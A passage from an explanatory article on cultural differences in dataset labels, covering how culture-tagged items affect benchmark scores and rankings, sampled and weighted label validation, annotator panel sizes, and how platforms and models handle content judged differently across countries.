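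Four French annotators then judged 500 of the norms and their accompanying actions. A norm counted as accepted if no more than one of the four objected, and 98% passed. This rule is lenient, but the result is still strong, because if every norm had the same level of support, about 94% of individual judgements would have to be favourable for 98% of norms to pass. The annotators agreed less often with the labels on actions meant to be immoral. At least three of the four rejected the label on 4.2% of these actions, and they split two to two on another 7.2%, which leaves about 89% accepted. The project's annotators were students, mostly of computer science, so they are a narrow sample of the French population.

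The shared norms made it easier to interpret a difference between languages. When Leteno and colleagues gave models a norm and a situation and asked them to choose an action, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model picked the moral one 94% of the time in English and 84% in French. A Llama model scored 98% and 97%. Since French people had accepted nearly all the norms, the researchers could reasonably suspect that Mistral had been trained on too little French. Some of the stories that Mistral answered differently in the two languages were ambiguous, which may account for part of the gap.

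But the 98% applies only to the norms in Moral Stories. Leteno and colleagues acknowledge that France and the United States differ strongly on norms absent from the dataset, such as those about carrying weapons. French annotators could have accepted every norm in the dataset and still disagreed with most Americans about guns.

### A subject lost to one phrase

Removing items by tag can also remove every sampled question in a subject. This would happen to Moral Scenarios in Global MMLU, where every sampled question had a tag. An example in *Let's Do a Thought Experiment* (2023) describes a narrator driving very fast, first on a racetrack and then in the suburbs. It asks in which of the two the narrator does something clearly wrong, "according to ordinary moral standards in the US as of 2020".

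These questions very probably come from ETHICS, since Dan Hendrycks was the lead author of both datasets and in both a first-person narrator describes a short everyday action that is or isn't "clearly" wrong. If so, researchers have classified the same kind of scenario in opposite ways. ETHICS includes these scenarios because they are uncontroversial, and the Indian majority agreed with about 94% of the labels, but Global MMLU classifies all those in its sample as culture-dependent.

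The tag comes from the mention of the US, so it is weak evidence about the scenarios themselves. Few people anywhere would defend speeding through a suburb. Singh and colleagues' annotators disagreed more about Moral Scenarios than about any other subject, perhaps because some judged the whole question and others only the scenario. Dropping every tagged item would remove the whole subject. It would be better to delete the mention of the US and have people from several cultures relabel the scenarios, which would show how many are stable.

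### How removal changes the subject mix

World Religions disappears too, since all of its sampled questions had a tag. This table shows what happens to the rest of the 2,850 questions when a builder keeps only the 2,058 without one:

| Subject group | Questions before | Questions after | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science, technology and mathematics | 950 | 927 | 33.3% | 45.0% |
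| Humanities | 650 | 208 | 22.8% | 10.1% |
| Social sciences | 600 | 392 | 21.1% | 19.1% |
| Medicine | 350 | 331 | 12.3% | 16.1% |
| Business | 200 | 164 | 7.0% | 8.0% |
| Other | 100 | 36 | 3.5% | 1.8% |

Keeping only the stable items makes a broad test of knowledge narrower, raising the share of questions on science, mathematics and medicine from 46% to 61%. This changes scores even if culture makes no difference to the model. A model that answers 55% of the questions correctly in those fields and 70% in all others would score 63.2% overall before the other items are removed and 60.8% after.

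Something like this happened when Singh and colleagues tested large open models, which averaged 66.8% on the culture-dependent questions and 61.6% on the rest. That makes cultural knowledge look easy for them. The researchers attributed the difference to subject, because models did better in the humanities and social sciences than in science and medicine. Models did worse on the culture-dependent questions in a smaller version of the test, which had 200 questions of each kind per language and a much more even mix of subjects.

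A builder can correct for most of this by giving each subject its original weight in the final score. That doesn't work for a subject with no questions left, and it is risky for one with only two or three.

### Whether removal changes the rankings

Many developers care less about a model's exact score than about which model performs best. Singh and colleagues ranked 14 models in each language on the full sample, then separately on the questions without a tag and on the culture-dependent questions. On the questions without a tag, an average of 3.4 models changed rank from the full sample, moving a total of 3.7 places. On the culture-dependent questions, an average of 5.7 models moved a total of 7.3 places. Singh and colleagues conclude that rankings depend heavily on which questions a test contains.

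Some of that contrast follows from how Singh and colleagues made the comparison. The untagged questions make up 72% of the full sample, so the ranking they produce can hardly differ much from the full one. The culture-dependent questions make up only 28%, and smaller sets give noisier rankings. A random set of 792 questions would also have reordered some of the models, and the comparison did not account for this.

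In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann and colleagues avoided both problems by comparing equal-sized sets of the two kinds of MMLU question. They ranked 29 models on each set, in English and five Nordic and Baltic languages, and compared the rankings with Kendall's tau. Tau is the share of model pairs in the same order in both rankings, minus the share in opposite orders. It ranged from 0.91 to 0.94, so the two rankings were almost identical in each language.

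The results from the 14 models can go on the same scale. When two neighbours in a ranking swap, one pair is reversed and the moves add up to two places. In general, the number of reversed pairs is at least half the total number of places moved and at most equal to it. Fourteen models make 91 pairs, so 7.3 places means that between 3.65 and 7.3 pairs were reversed:

| Rankings compared | Models | Pairs reversed | Kendall's tau |
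|---|---|---|---|
| Untagged questions and full sample | 14 | 2–4% | 0.92–0.96 |
| Culture-dependent questions and full sample | 14 | 4–8% | 0.84–0.92 |
| Culture-dependent and untagged questions | 29 | 3–5% | 0.91–0.94 |

The two studies are closer than their conclusions suggest, and the choice of models probably explains much of the remaining difference. The 29 models ranged from 0.4 billion to 123 billion parameters, and no plausible selection of questions would rank the smallest above the largest. The smallest of the other study's 14 models had 7 billion parameters, so fewer of its comparisons were that easy. Thellmann and colleagues divided the 29 models into four size groups, and only 91 of the 406 possible pairs are in the same group. If all the reversals happened within groups, they affected between 13% and 20% of those pairs, so a developer choosing between two models of similar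 size shouldn't rely on a tau of 0.91.

The choice of languages also matters. In Lithuanian, which both studies covered, only two of the 14 models changed rank on the culture-dependent questions, compared with 12 in Chinese.

### What a translated test misses

All of these rankings come from MMLU questions, whose cultural content is mostly American. The high tau shows that a Swedish translation of MMLU would rank models in much the same way without its American questions, but not how it would rank them if it included questions about Swedish culture.

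Thellmann and colleagues investigated this with seven tests originally written in Swedish, Danish, Norwegian, Estonian or Lithuanian. Strong models do well on almost any test, so a simple correlation with translated MMLU would prove little. The researchers first predicted each model's score on the local test from its size and its score on a reading test in the same language:

local score = a + b₁ × log(size) + b₂ × reading score

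They then added the model's score on translated MMLU as a third predictor and measured how much the prediction improved. For Skolprov, a set of Swedish university entrance and professional licensing questions, the first version explained 85.6% of the variation between models and the second 98.4%. Translated MMLU had accounted for 12.8 of the 14.4 points that were left, or 89%. The last column gives this figure for each test:

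| Local test | Culture-dependent questions | Tau with translated MMLU | Remaining variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish entrance and licensing exams | 14% | 0.89 | 89% |
| Lithuanian exams | 69% | 0.87 | 69% |
| Norwegian broadcaster's quizzes | 86% | 0.85 | 62% |
| Estonian school exams | 45% | 0.88 | 53% |
| Estonian exams (second set) | 17% | 0.72 | 32% |
| Danish citizenship and residence tests | 95% | 0.82 | 18% |
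| Facts about Sweden | 98% | 0.51 | 5% |

The first four results held up whichever family of models the researchers left out, but the next two were less stable. For the facts about Sweden, the improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.24). Translated MMLU can't provide much of the information a developer would need about such facts, though a test with only 29 models doesn't prove that it provides none.

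Thellmann and colleagues explain the pattern mainly by overlap in content. Most of the Swedish exam questions are about medicine, mathematics and physics, which MMLU also covers. MMLU has nothing comparable on Swedish personalities and events. The share of culture-dependent questions explains the pattern less well, since the Norwegian quizzes have a very high share and translated MMLU still predicts results on them fairly well.

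The answer format may also partly explain why the Swedish facts test ranks models differently from MMLU. It is the only test in which models had to write their own answers instead of choosing from a list. The Danish tests have nearly as much local content, but they are multiple-choice and their ranking is much closer to MMLU's. Either the open format moved the Swedish ranking away from MMLU's, or knowing how Denmark is governed is closer to what MMLU tests than knowing who is famous in Sweden. Asking the Swedish questions again as multiple choice would help to show which.

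These findings are consistent if the harm from dropping items depends on whose culture the items concern. Removing American questions from a Swedish test probably does little harm to its rankings, but the Danish citizenship and residence tests would have almost no questions left without their Danish ones.

The argument about moral disputes doesn't justify dropping those questions. Most of them have a right answer that a well-informed Dane can confirm, so they need an in-culture annotator rather than a compromise between cultures. Stable-only validation drops them along with questions about capital punishment. In CREHate, keeping only the posts that all five countries labelled alike would remove 44% of the dataset. That would include the remark about Malays, which may have no single right label, but also the post with the slur for Aboriginal Australians, which the Australian annotators had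 already labelled correctly.

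## Dividing a limited validation budget

A builder who can't afford to check every question about Denmark doesn't have to drop them all. Checking a random selection costs much less and gives an estimate of how many of the others are wrong. The cost of any such plan follows from a simple formula:

judgements = items × cultures × annotators per culture

Fully validating a dataset of 10,000 items for five cultures, with five annotators from each, takes 25 judgements per item, or 250,000 in total. If 1,000 of the items are culture-dependent, the builder could check all of those plus a random 500 of the other 9,000. That takes 1,500 × 25 = 37,500 judgements, or 15% of the total for full validation.

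The formula assumes that people from every culture judge every item, which isn't always necessary. For example, only Chinese annotators need to say what upright chopsticks mean in China. If each of the 1,000 culture-dependent items concerns one known culture, five annotators from that culture are enough, and those items take 5,000 judgements instead of 25,000. This saving applies only to items with a right answer, because the builder has to ask people from all five cultures to find out whether they would all call a remark offensive.

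The calculations in the rest of this section also assume that each item has one right answer. When informed people from different cultures disagree about an item, its label can be right for one culture and wrong for another, so the dataset has no single error rate to estimate.

### What an unchecked tenth can hide

Suppose that the labels in this dataset contain the following errors:

| | Items | Wrong labels | Error rate |
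|---|---|---|---|
| Culture-dependent | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |
| Culturally stable | 9,000 | 270 | 3% |
| Whole dataset | 10,000 | 570 | 5.7% |

The error rates are invented. The one-in-ten share is similar to the proportion of culturally sensitive items that Saakyan and colleagues estimated for safety datasets, though they measured disagreement, not error. We assume for now that a panel of in-culture annotators always finds the right answer.

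A builder who validates only the stable items would find the 270 wrong labels among them and report an error rate of 3%. That figure is accurate if the builder then drops the culture-dependent items, but if they stay in, the dataset's true error rate is nearly twice as high.

With nothing known about the unchecked tenth, all of its labels could be right or all of them could be wrong:

- If all 1,000 are right, the dataset has 270 wrong labels, or 2.7%.
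- If all 1,000 are wrong, it has 1,270, or 12.7%.

The gap between these bounds is 10 percentage points because the builder left 10% of the items unchecked, so checking the stable items more carefully can't narrow it. But if the builder also checks 100 randomly chosen culture-dependent items and finds 30 wrong, the error rate for that group is probably between 21% and 39%, which puts the rate for the whole dataset between about 4.8% and 6.6%. The extra checks take 2,500 judgements, on top of the 225,000 for the stable items, and reduce the uncertainty from 10 points to about 2.

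### Estimating from a sample

Sampled validation applies the same idea to the whole dataset. In the simplest version, the builder checks 1,000 randomly chosen items out of the 10,000. On average, the sample will contain 100 culture-dependent items, 30 of them with wrong labels, and 900 stable items, 27 with wrong labels. That makes 57 wrong labels in 1,000, which matches the true rate of 5.7%.

If some items have a better chance of selection than others, the builder has to allow for it. Under the plan that costs 37,500 judgements, the builder checks every culture-dependent item but only one stable item in 18. The checks should find about 300 wrong labels in the first group and 15 in the second. Dividing 315 by 1,500 would give an error rate of 21%, which is far too high. Each stable item in the sample stands for 18 items in the dataset, so the correct estimate is:

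(300 × 1 + 15 × 18) / 10,000 = 5.7%

A sample can also correct other figures that depend on the labels. Suppose the items are comments and the annotators labelled 2,000 of them, or 20%, as hateful. Among the culture-dependent comments, they missed 250 insults and marked 50 harmless comments as hateful. Among the stable comments, they made 135 mistakes of each kind, which cancel out. The true number of hateful comments is therefore 2,000 + 250 − 50 = 2,200, or 22%.

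To estimate this, the builder counts "hate" as 1 and "non-hate" as 0, averages the existing labels, and adds the average correction from the sample:

estimate = (1/N) × [sum of f_i over all items + sum of (Y_i − f_i) / π_i over the checked items]

Here N is the number of items, f_i is the existing label, Y_i is the label after checking, and π_i is the item's chance of selection. In a random sample of 1,000, the checks will on average find 20 more missed insults than false alarms. The average correction is 20 / 1,000, or 2 percentage points, so the estimate is 20% + 2% = 22%.

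The division by π_i is what makes this work. Take a hateful comment with the label 0 and a one-in-ten chance of selection. Nine times in ten, nobody checks it and it contributes 0 to the total. One time in ten, somebody does, and it contributes 0 + (1 − 0) / 0.1 = 10. Its average contribution is 1, which is the right label. In general, an item's expected contribution is:

f_i + π_i × (Y_i − f_i) / π_i = Y_i

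If an item has no chance of selection, π_i is zero and the division is impossible. The item always contributes its existing label, f_i, even if that label is wrong. Stable-only validation therefore leaves all 1,000 culture-dependent comments uncorrected. Even if the builder checked all 9,000 stable comments and found that the mistakes in each direction cancelled out, the resulting estimate that 20% of the comments are hateful would still be 2 points too low.

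If some items have a very small chance of selection, the estimate is still right on average but varies widely from one sample to the next. An item with a one in 1,000 chance counts 1,000 times if the builder draws it.

### Getting more from each check

The correction is an old one. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, trace it to the "difference estimator" of survey statistics and extend it to medians, regressions and other calculations. They had in mind scientists with many cheap predictions from a machine-learning system and a few reliable measurements, but the existing labels in a dataset can take the place of the predictions. For an average, the 95% confidence interval is:

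estimate ± 1.96 × √(σ²_(f−Y) / n + σ²_f / N)

The first term depends on how much the corrections vary and on n, the number of checked items. The second arises because only N items from a larger population have existing labels, so it doesn't apply if the builder only wants to describe the dataset itself. When most existing labels are right, most corrections are zero and the first term is small. For the share of hateful comments, 1,000 checks give a standard error of 0.75 percentage points with the existing labels and 1.31 without them. Reaching 0.75 points without them would take about 3,000 checks.

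Angelopoulos and colleagues found that using model predictions reduced the amount of labelled data needed by very different amounts across real datasets. To show that more than 20% of galaxies have spiral arms, they needed 189 human-labelled images with a computer-vision model and 449 without it. In a study of income and private health insurance, the saving was proportionally much smaller, from 6,653 records to 5,569. Treating the predictions as correct gave a confidence interval that missed the true value in every application.

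They also adapt the method to cases where the checked items are not typical of the whole dataset, by giving more weight to the kinds of item that the sample under-represents. Every kind of item must still have some chance of being checked, because no weight can make up for a kind that is missing altogether. The adjustment therefore doesn't work for a sample that contains only stable items.

*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) introduces a closely related method, design-based supervised learning. Social scientists often have a language model label thousands of documents and then analyse the labels as if they were correct. In a simulation with 90% accurate labels, a 95% confidence interval calculated this way contained the true value only about 40% of the time. In design-based supervised learning, experts label a sample drawn so that every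 document has a known, nonzero chance of selection. A statistical model trained on this sample then predicts the expert's label from the language model's label and other information about the document. These predictions replace f_i in the formula. To keep a document's own expert label from influencing its prediction, the researchers split the documents into groups and predict the labels in each group with a model trained on the other groups.

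They tested the method on 18 datasets. The table shows three for which they estimated how common each category was, using 100 expert labels. The last two columns give the typical size of the error in percentage points:

| Task | Accuracy of cheap labels | Bias if nobody corrects them | Error using expert labels alone | Error using both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 77.6% | 9.0 points | 5.0 | 4.3 |
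| Toxicity | 56.6% | 34.8 points | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Hate speech (average of six categories) | 35.9% | 9.8 points | 3.7 | 3.6 |

The correction removed nearly all of the bias, even for toxicity, where the cheap labels were little better than guesses. But poor labels add hardly any information, so most of the precision came from the 100 expert labels. An error of 4 or 5 points is still large, so a builder whose existing labels are poor should budget for more checks.

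If the cheap labels are very poor, the simple correction can be less precise than using the checked labels alone. With the raw toxicity labels as f_i, the error would have been about 5.6 points, compared with 5.0 from the expert labels alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that avoids this by multiplying the cheap labels by a weight, λ, throughout the formula. A weight of 1 gives the ordinary correction, and a weight of 0 ignores the cheap labels. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, and with a well-chosen weight it is never less precise than an estimate from the checked labels alone.

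These methods estimate totals and averages but don't identify which unchecked labels are wrong. Egami and colleagues say theirs doesn't suit projects that need a correct label for each document. After a random check of 1,000 items in the invented dataset, about 513 wrong labels would remain. The builder would know roughly how many, but a model trained on the dataset would still learn from those errors.

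### How many checks each group should get

A simple random sample uses about 900 of its 1,000 checks on stable items, of which only 27 have wrong labels. The best split for estimating the overall error rate moves some of those checks to the culture-dependent items, but not most of them. The rule for finding this split is called Neyman allocation, after the statistician Jerzy Neyman.

Let W be a group's share of the dataset, n the number of checks it gets, and S the standard deviation of its errors, which is √(p(1 − p)) for an error rate of p. The variance of the estimated error rate is then:

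variance = W₁²S₁² / n₁ + W₂²S₂² / n₂

Moving one check from group 2 to group 1 lowers the first term by about W₁²S₁² / n₁² and raises the second by about W₂²S₂² / n₂². The move is worthwhile until the two amounts are equal, which happens when the checks are in proportion to W × S:

- Culture-dependent: 0.1 × √(0.3 × 0.7) = 0.046
- Culturally stable: 0.9 × √(0.03 × 0.97) = 0.154

The culture-dependent tenth should therefore get 0.046 / (0.046 + 0.154) = 23% of the checks, or about 230 of 1,000. This table compares the result with other splits:

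| Culture-dependent items checked | Stable items checked | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| About 100, left to chance | About 900 | 0.73 |
| Exactly 100 | 900 | 0.69 |
| 230 | 770 | 0.63 |
| 500 | 500 | 0.72 |
| 800 | 200 | 1.10 |

These figures leave out an adjustment for sampling from a finite dataset, which would lower most of them slightly. A simple random sample would need about 1,350 checks to match the Neyman split, which therefore saves about 350 checks, or 8,800 judgements. Concentrating checks too heavily on the culture-dependent items is worse than ignoring the groups, because the stable items make up 90% of the dataset and even a small mistake in estimating their error rate affects the total.

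The builder won't know the two error rates in advance, but a small pilot can provide rough estimates, and the rule works well even if they are inaccurate. Checking anywhere from 150 to 350 culture-dependent items gives a standard error of about 0.65 or less. If one group costs more to check, its share should fall in proportion to the square root of the cost per check. For example, if culture-dependent items cost four times as much to check as stable ones, the ratio of culture-dependent to stable checks would halve, leaving culture-dependent items with about 13% of the total.

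A builder who wants a separate error rate for each culture needs more checks. Dividing the 230 equally among five cultures leaves 46 for each, and an estimate of 30% from 46 items could easily be off by 13 points. Checking about 80 items per culture reduces that margin to 10 points.

The best split for measuring errors is also not the best one for fixing them:

| Plan | Judgements | Wrong labels found | Standard error of the error rate |
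|---|---|---|---|
| Full validation | 250,000 | 570 | 0 |
| Stable-only validation | 225,000 | 270 | No estimate for the whole dataset |
| All culture-dependent items and 500 stable ones | 37,500 | 315 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 items at random | 25,000 | 57 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 items, Neyman split | 25,000 | 92 | 0.63 |

The plan that includes every culture-dependent item costs 50% more than the Neyman split and measures the overall error rate slightly less well. But it finds more than three times as many wrong labels, and correcting them would reduce the error rate from 5.7% to about 2.6%. It also finds more wrong labels than stable-only validation, at a sixth of the cost. For training data, where each wrong label does some harm, this plan is probably the best of the five for its price. A builder who only wants to publish an error rate would do better with the Neyman split.

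### When the sorting is wrong

These plans depend on knowing which items are culture-dependent. If GPT-5.2 sorted the invented dataset as well as it sorted English exam questions, finding 61.7% of the culture-dependent items and 84.5% of the stable ones, 383 of the 1,000 culture-dependent items would land in the pile thought stable, and 1,395 stable items would land in the other pile. If the items the model misses have the same error rate as those it finds, the piles look like this:

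| | Items | Culture-dependent | Wrong labels | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thought culture-dependent | 2,012 | 617 | 227 | 11.3% |
| Thought stable | 7,988 | 383 | 343 | 4.3% |

More than half of the 570 wrong labels are now in the pile thought to be stable. A builder who checked only the other pile would find 227 wrong labels and not know how many remained. Checking only the stable pile would find the other 343, but it would now leave 2,012 items unchecked, so the overall error rate could be anywhere from 3.4% to 23.6%.

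A sample drawn from both piles still gives an unbiased estimate, because every item had a known chance of selection. Poor sorting only makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 checks and the best split between these piles, the standard error is 0.71 points, compared with 0.63 for perfect sorting and 0.73 for no sorting, so most of the benefit of sorting is lost.

The sample can also show how many culture-dependent items the sorting missed. A random 500 items from the pile thought stable would include about 24 of them. If the annotators explain why they changed a label, the builder can see what the model missed and sort the dataset again.

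*ACT as Human* (2025) deals with a similar problem in data labelled by a language model. A model then reviews the labels and flags probable mistakes for people to check. In the experiments on cost, the ideal number of human checks would equal the number of wrong labels. But the model missed some of the wrong labels, so classifiers trained on the result did slightly worse than they should have on all six datasets. Adding 10% more human checks nearly closed the gap on four datasets and narrowed it considerably on the other two. The experiments did not involve cultural norms, where a model may miss a much larger share of the mistakes, so a 10% buffer may not be enough. Using part of the buffer to check randomly chosen items would show whether it is.

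### More items or more annotators per item

The examples so far assume that a panel is always right, but in-culture annotators also make mistakes. So a builder with a fixed budget has to choose between checking more items and having more people check each one.

Suppose the labels have two options, the annotators come from the right culture, and each is right 90% of the time, independently of the others. A builder who has 5,000 judgements to spend could divide them in several ways. The true error rate is still 5.7%:

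| Annotators per item | Items checked | Error rate the builder would measure, on average | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 14.6% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1,667 | 8.2% | 0.67 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 6.5% | 0.78 |
| 9 | 556 | 5.8% | 0.99 |

With one annotator per item, the estimated share of bad labels is precise but far too high. Most of the labels are right, so an annotator who is wrong one time in ten will wrongly reject good labels much more often than they wrongly accept bad ones. Checking more items can't remove this bias, but a larger panel outvotes most individual mistakes. In this example, five to nine annotators per item give the best overall accuracy.

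Recent research on the same trade-off mostly has a different goal, which is to tell reliably which of two AI models gives answers closer to people's. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, simulated this comparison using distributions fitted to real datasets. One model answered just as people did, and the other did the same with some noise added. They then measured how many items and annotators it took to detect the difference. Five to ten annotators per item were often too few. When they compared average ratings, a test with 1,000 items needed at least 25 annotators per item. But when they counted how often one model came closer to people's answers than the other, adding items helped more than adding annotators.

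Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, extended the simulation to categorical labels. For each of their five datasets, which included *D3CODE*, 1,000 judgements or fewer were enough on at least one measure, nearly always with more than ten annotators per item. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, turn the results into a rule of thumb that adding items is generally better when the test compares a model with the majority vote, while adding annotators is better when it compares the model with the full range of people's answers.

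The first half of that rule seems to depend on the dataset. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) resampled real annotations instead of fitting distributions to them. Accuracy against the majority vote worked best with one annotator per item for one set of toxicity labels, but with 100 for *D3CODE*, where detecting the difference between the models took 10,000 judgements. *D3CODE* deliberately includes many contentious comments, so the majority may change from one small panel to the next. Culture-dependent items are likely to have the same problem.

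The same study also accounted for annotators usually labelling many items each. In the toxicity data, the same people labelled each batch of 20 comments, so one unusually strict annotator could affect all 20. Accounting for this raised the number of judgements needed for the accuracy comparison from 500 to 2,500. So 5,000 judgements are less informative if they come from five Singaporeans checking 1,000 items each than from 50 checking 100 each. The study leaves differences between cultural groups to future work.

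By contrast, *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) found that spreading a fixed budget over more items worked better than concentrating it on fewer. The study used a few of a panel's votes to predict the panel's labels in three collections of conversations labelled for emotion. This held for all 15 budgets tested, and 14 of the differences were statistically significant. More votes on the same item also helped, but with diminishing returns. The first additional vote improved the predictions 2.6 to 3.1 times as much as the second.

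These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies had different goals. None of them measured how well a panel finds wrong labels. The smallest budgets in the simulations also don't transfer to validation. For *D3CODE*, one comparison succeeded with 1,000 judgements, 100 on each of ten items. Ten items were enough because the simulated noise affected 30% of the answers and could fall on any item. Ten random items from the invented dataset would include, on average, one culture-dependent item, and checking it would reveal almost nothing about the other 999 culture-dependent items.

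*Who and What?* (2026) warns that calls for many annotations per item can exclude research groups with little money. It suggests using existing datasets to find out which kinds of items different groups of annotators disagree on, and spending the budget on those items. A dataset builder could have five people check most items and more people check the items on which the first five disagree, provided that every item keeps some chance of selection.

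### When the errors fall on one group

An overall error rate can look acceptable even if most of the errors affect the same people. Mishra and Gorana (2021), in *Who Decides if AI is Fair?*, came across this while testing whether speech recognition from Amazon, Google and Microsoft worked equally well for urban and rural speakers in India. They recorded 112 school and college students speaking English, their second language, and hired experienced freelance transcribers to write down what the students said. These transcripts were the answer key. For each recording, they calculated the word error rate:

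word error rate = (substituted words + deleted words + inserted words) / words in the human transcript

All three systems seemed to do worse for the rural students when measured against the raw transcripts. The research team first reviewed the transcripts to restore the original wording where transcribers had corrected a speaker's grammar or shortened a sentence. In a second review, they added fillers such as "umm" and unfinished words that the transcribers had left out. After these corrections, the gap between urban and rural speakers disappeared.

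The rural students' English had more grammatical mistakes, such as a misplaced article or a wrong preposition. The transcribers, who lived in cities, corrected these mistakes against their instructions. The software wrote down what the students had actually said, which was scored as an error because it didn't match the transcribers' version. Changing the transcripts to match the students' words therefore improved the software's measured performance for rural speakers only.

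The study is small, and Mishra and Gorana report no significance test for the gap. The people who cleaned the transcripts were also on the audit team, so they may have known which result to expect. The explanation is still convincing because each recording has a right answer that anyone can check by listening. The mistakes were also systematic, because the transcribers replaced what they heard with what they thought was correct.

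Mishra and Gorana describe the cleaning as expensive but don't give the cost. They probably could have found the problem for less by cleaning a random sample of recordings from each group and using the average correction to adjust that group's error rate. The sample would have needed enough rural recordings to estimate the rural correction separately, because checking only urban recordings would have revealed little to correct and left the false gap in place.

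## Using labels that differ between cultures

Mishra and Gorana could correct their transcripts because each recording had one right answer. When informed people from different cultures disagree about an item, full validation can't produce a single right answer, so the builder has to decide what label, if any, to give the item.

Elswah (2024) interviewed content moderators for *Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media*, a study for the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit. Under TikTok's rules, a video of a woman in short sleeves was unacceptable if it came from a Gulf country but acceptable if it came from Tunisia.

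### Five labels for one video

TikTok's rule doesn't show what most people in either place think. Suppose a dataset builder asks them. Of 20 annotators in a Gulf country, 14 call the video unacceptable, and of 20 in Tunisia, two do. The builder has at least five options:

| Option | Label for the video |
|---|---|
| One written standard for all | Whatever the standard says about clothing, in both countries |
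| One label per culture | Unacceptable in the Gulf country, acceptable in Tunisia |
| Full distribution of votes | 70% unacceptable in the Gulf country, 10% in Tunisia |
| Dropping the item | None |
| The strictest group's label | Unacceptable in both countries |

*Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025) compares moderation in Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua. It reports that Meta, X and YouTube mostly apply one standard worldwide. Moderators find a single standard easier to learn, and companies say it helps them resist governments that want to silence critics. But moderators in North Africa had to approve videos that were immodest by local norms. Tamil users said platforms ignored caste-based harassment because the rules, written in the United States, did not mention caste.

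TikTok's approach is closer to one label per culture. It allowed Kenyans to post about khat, a plant that people chew as a stimulant, but removed such videos if they came from Tanzania. This respects local norms at the expense of people who want to change them, such as a woman in the Gulf who posts the video as a protest. Someone also has to draw the boundaries between cultures. TikTok later merged its Gulf region with one that included Egypt and Lebanon, where short sleeves had been acceptable. Unless it kept separate rules within the merged region, it must have judged videos from one group of countries by the other group's rule. Moderators told Elswah and colleagues that they often forgot which interpretation applied where.

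Keeping the full distribution of votes preserves the views of the six Gulf annotators who accepted the video, which a single label for their country would hide. The builder should report each country's votes separately, because the pooled figure of 40% could also come from two countries that each split 40 to 60. With only 20 annotators, the Gulf figure of 70% has a margin of error of about 20 points. A platform using these votes still has to decide what share of annotators must object to justify removing a video.

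Dropping the video avoids choosing a label, but a moderation system trained without such videos will still have to classify them, using whatever it learned from other material.

Using the strictest group's label protects people who would be offended, but it removes many posts. In CREHate, it would label all 692 posts on which the five countries disagreed as "hate". It also becomes less reliable as the number of groups grows. If each country's panel independently has a 10% chance of labelling a harmless post "hate", at least one of five panels will do so 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% of the time. With 21 countries, the figure is 89%. Companies sometimes apply the strictest law similarly. A former policy employee told Elswah that it was simpler to apply the strictest policy required by regulation in a major market, such as Europe, to every country.

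It is usually best to publish a dataset with its votes broken down by country. Users can calculate each country's label or the strictest label from the votes, or use them to decide which items to drop, but they can't recover the votes from the results. They also can't work out from the votes what a written standard should say, though they can see who would disagree with it.

### Applying a rule or recording opinions

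The wording of the task determines whether annotators' votes record their own opinions. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes prescriptive labelling, where annotators apply a single belief stated in the guidelines, from descriptive labelling, where they give their own views.

They tested the difference by randomly assigning 60 annotators to three groups of 20, all of whom labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not:

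| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Asked whether they personally felt the post was hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Asked whether it met the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Asked the same, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The detailed guidelines made people far more consistent, but the short definition made no clear difference. This suggests that many datasets with brief instructions mostly record the annotators' opinions, even if the datasets' builders believe they applied a definition. People's high agreement under the detailed guidelines doesn't show that those guidelines were right.

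Prescriptive labelling is most justified when a system has to enforce a policy. A platform must treat identical posts the same way, however strict the moderator, and its users need to know the rule. Disagreement between annotators is then useful for quality control, because it means someone misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are unclear. With descriptive labels, disagreement may be a mistake or a real difference of opinion, so a low kappa is only weak evidence of poor data.

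The case against a single rule is that it imposes somebody's view on everyone. Röttger and colleagues reply that written guidelines at least make the view visible, so that people can challenge it. But people can see the guidelines only if they are public, and in 2021 it took a whistleblower to reveal 300 pages of Facebook's. Even a public rule may not show where it came from. A moderator who applied Meta's list of dangerous organisations perfectly would also be applying American, EU and British foreign policy, because, as a former employee told Elswah, the company had built the list mainly by combining those governments' official lists.

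Descriptive labelling needs dozens or even hundreds of people to measure the range of opinion on one item. One study that Röttger and colleagues cite collected labels from 641 annotators but covered only 15 examples. Röttger and colleagues consider neither method better in general and advise builders to choose based on how they intend to use the data. If builders leave the choice unclear, they get labels that neither follow one rule nor properly represent several views.

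A platform can also use both methods, surveying opinions before it writes a rule and then training annotators to apply it. The survey would show which annotators disagree with the rule. They would include 14 of the 20 Gulf annotators if the rule allowed short sleeves everywhere, or 18 of the 20 Tunisians if it banned them everywhere.

Rules also change, and *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes recording the guideline behind each label. If a platform dropped its rule on sleeves, it could then review only the labels that depended on that rule. Most datasets don't record this connection, so their builders would have to search all the labels again.

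### Models tested against each country's labels

When Lee and colleagues tested a November 2023 version of GPT-4 on CREHate, its accuracy was about six points higher against the American labels than against the Singaporean ones. On posts where all five of a country's annotators agreed, GPT-4 still matched 95% of the American labels and 87% of the Singaporean ones. This suggests that the gap wasn't simply due to Singaporeans agreeing with one another less than Americans did, but it doesn't completely rule that out, because the two countries' annotators were unanimous on different sets of posts.

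The researchers then added a country's name to the question, asking whether a post was hateful in Singapore, for example. The table shows how often GPT-4 matched each country's labels with and without that country's name:

| Country | No country named | Own country named |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 79.7% | 79.7% |
| United States | 80.6% | 80.3% |
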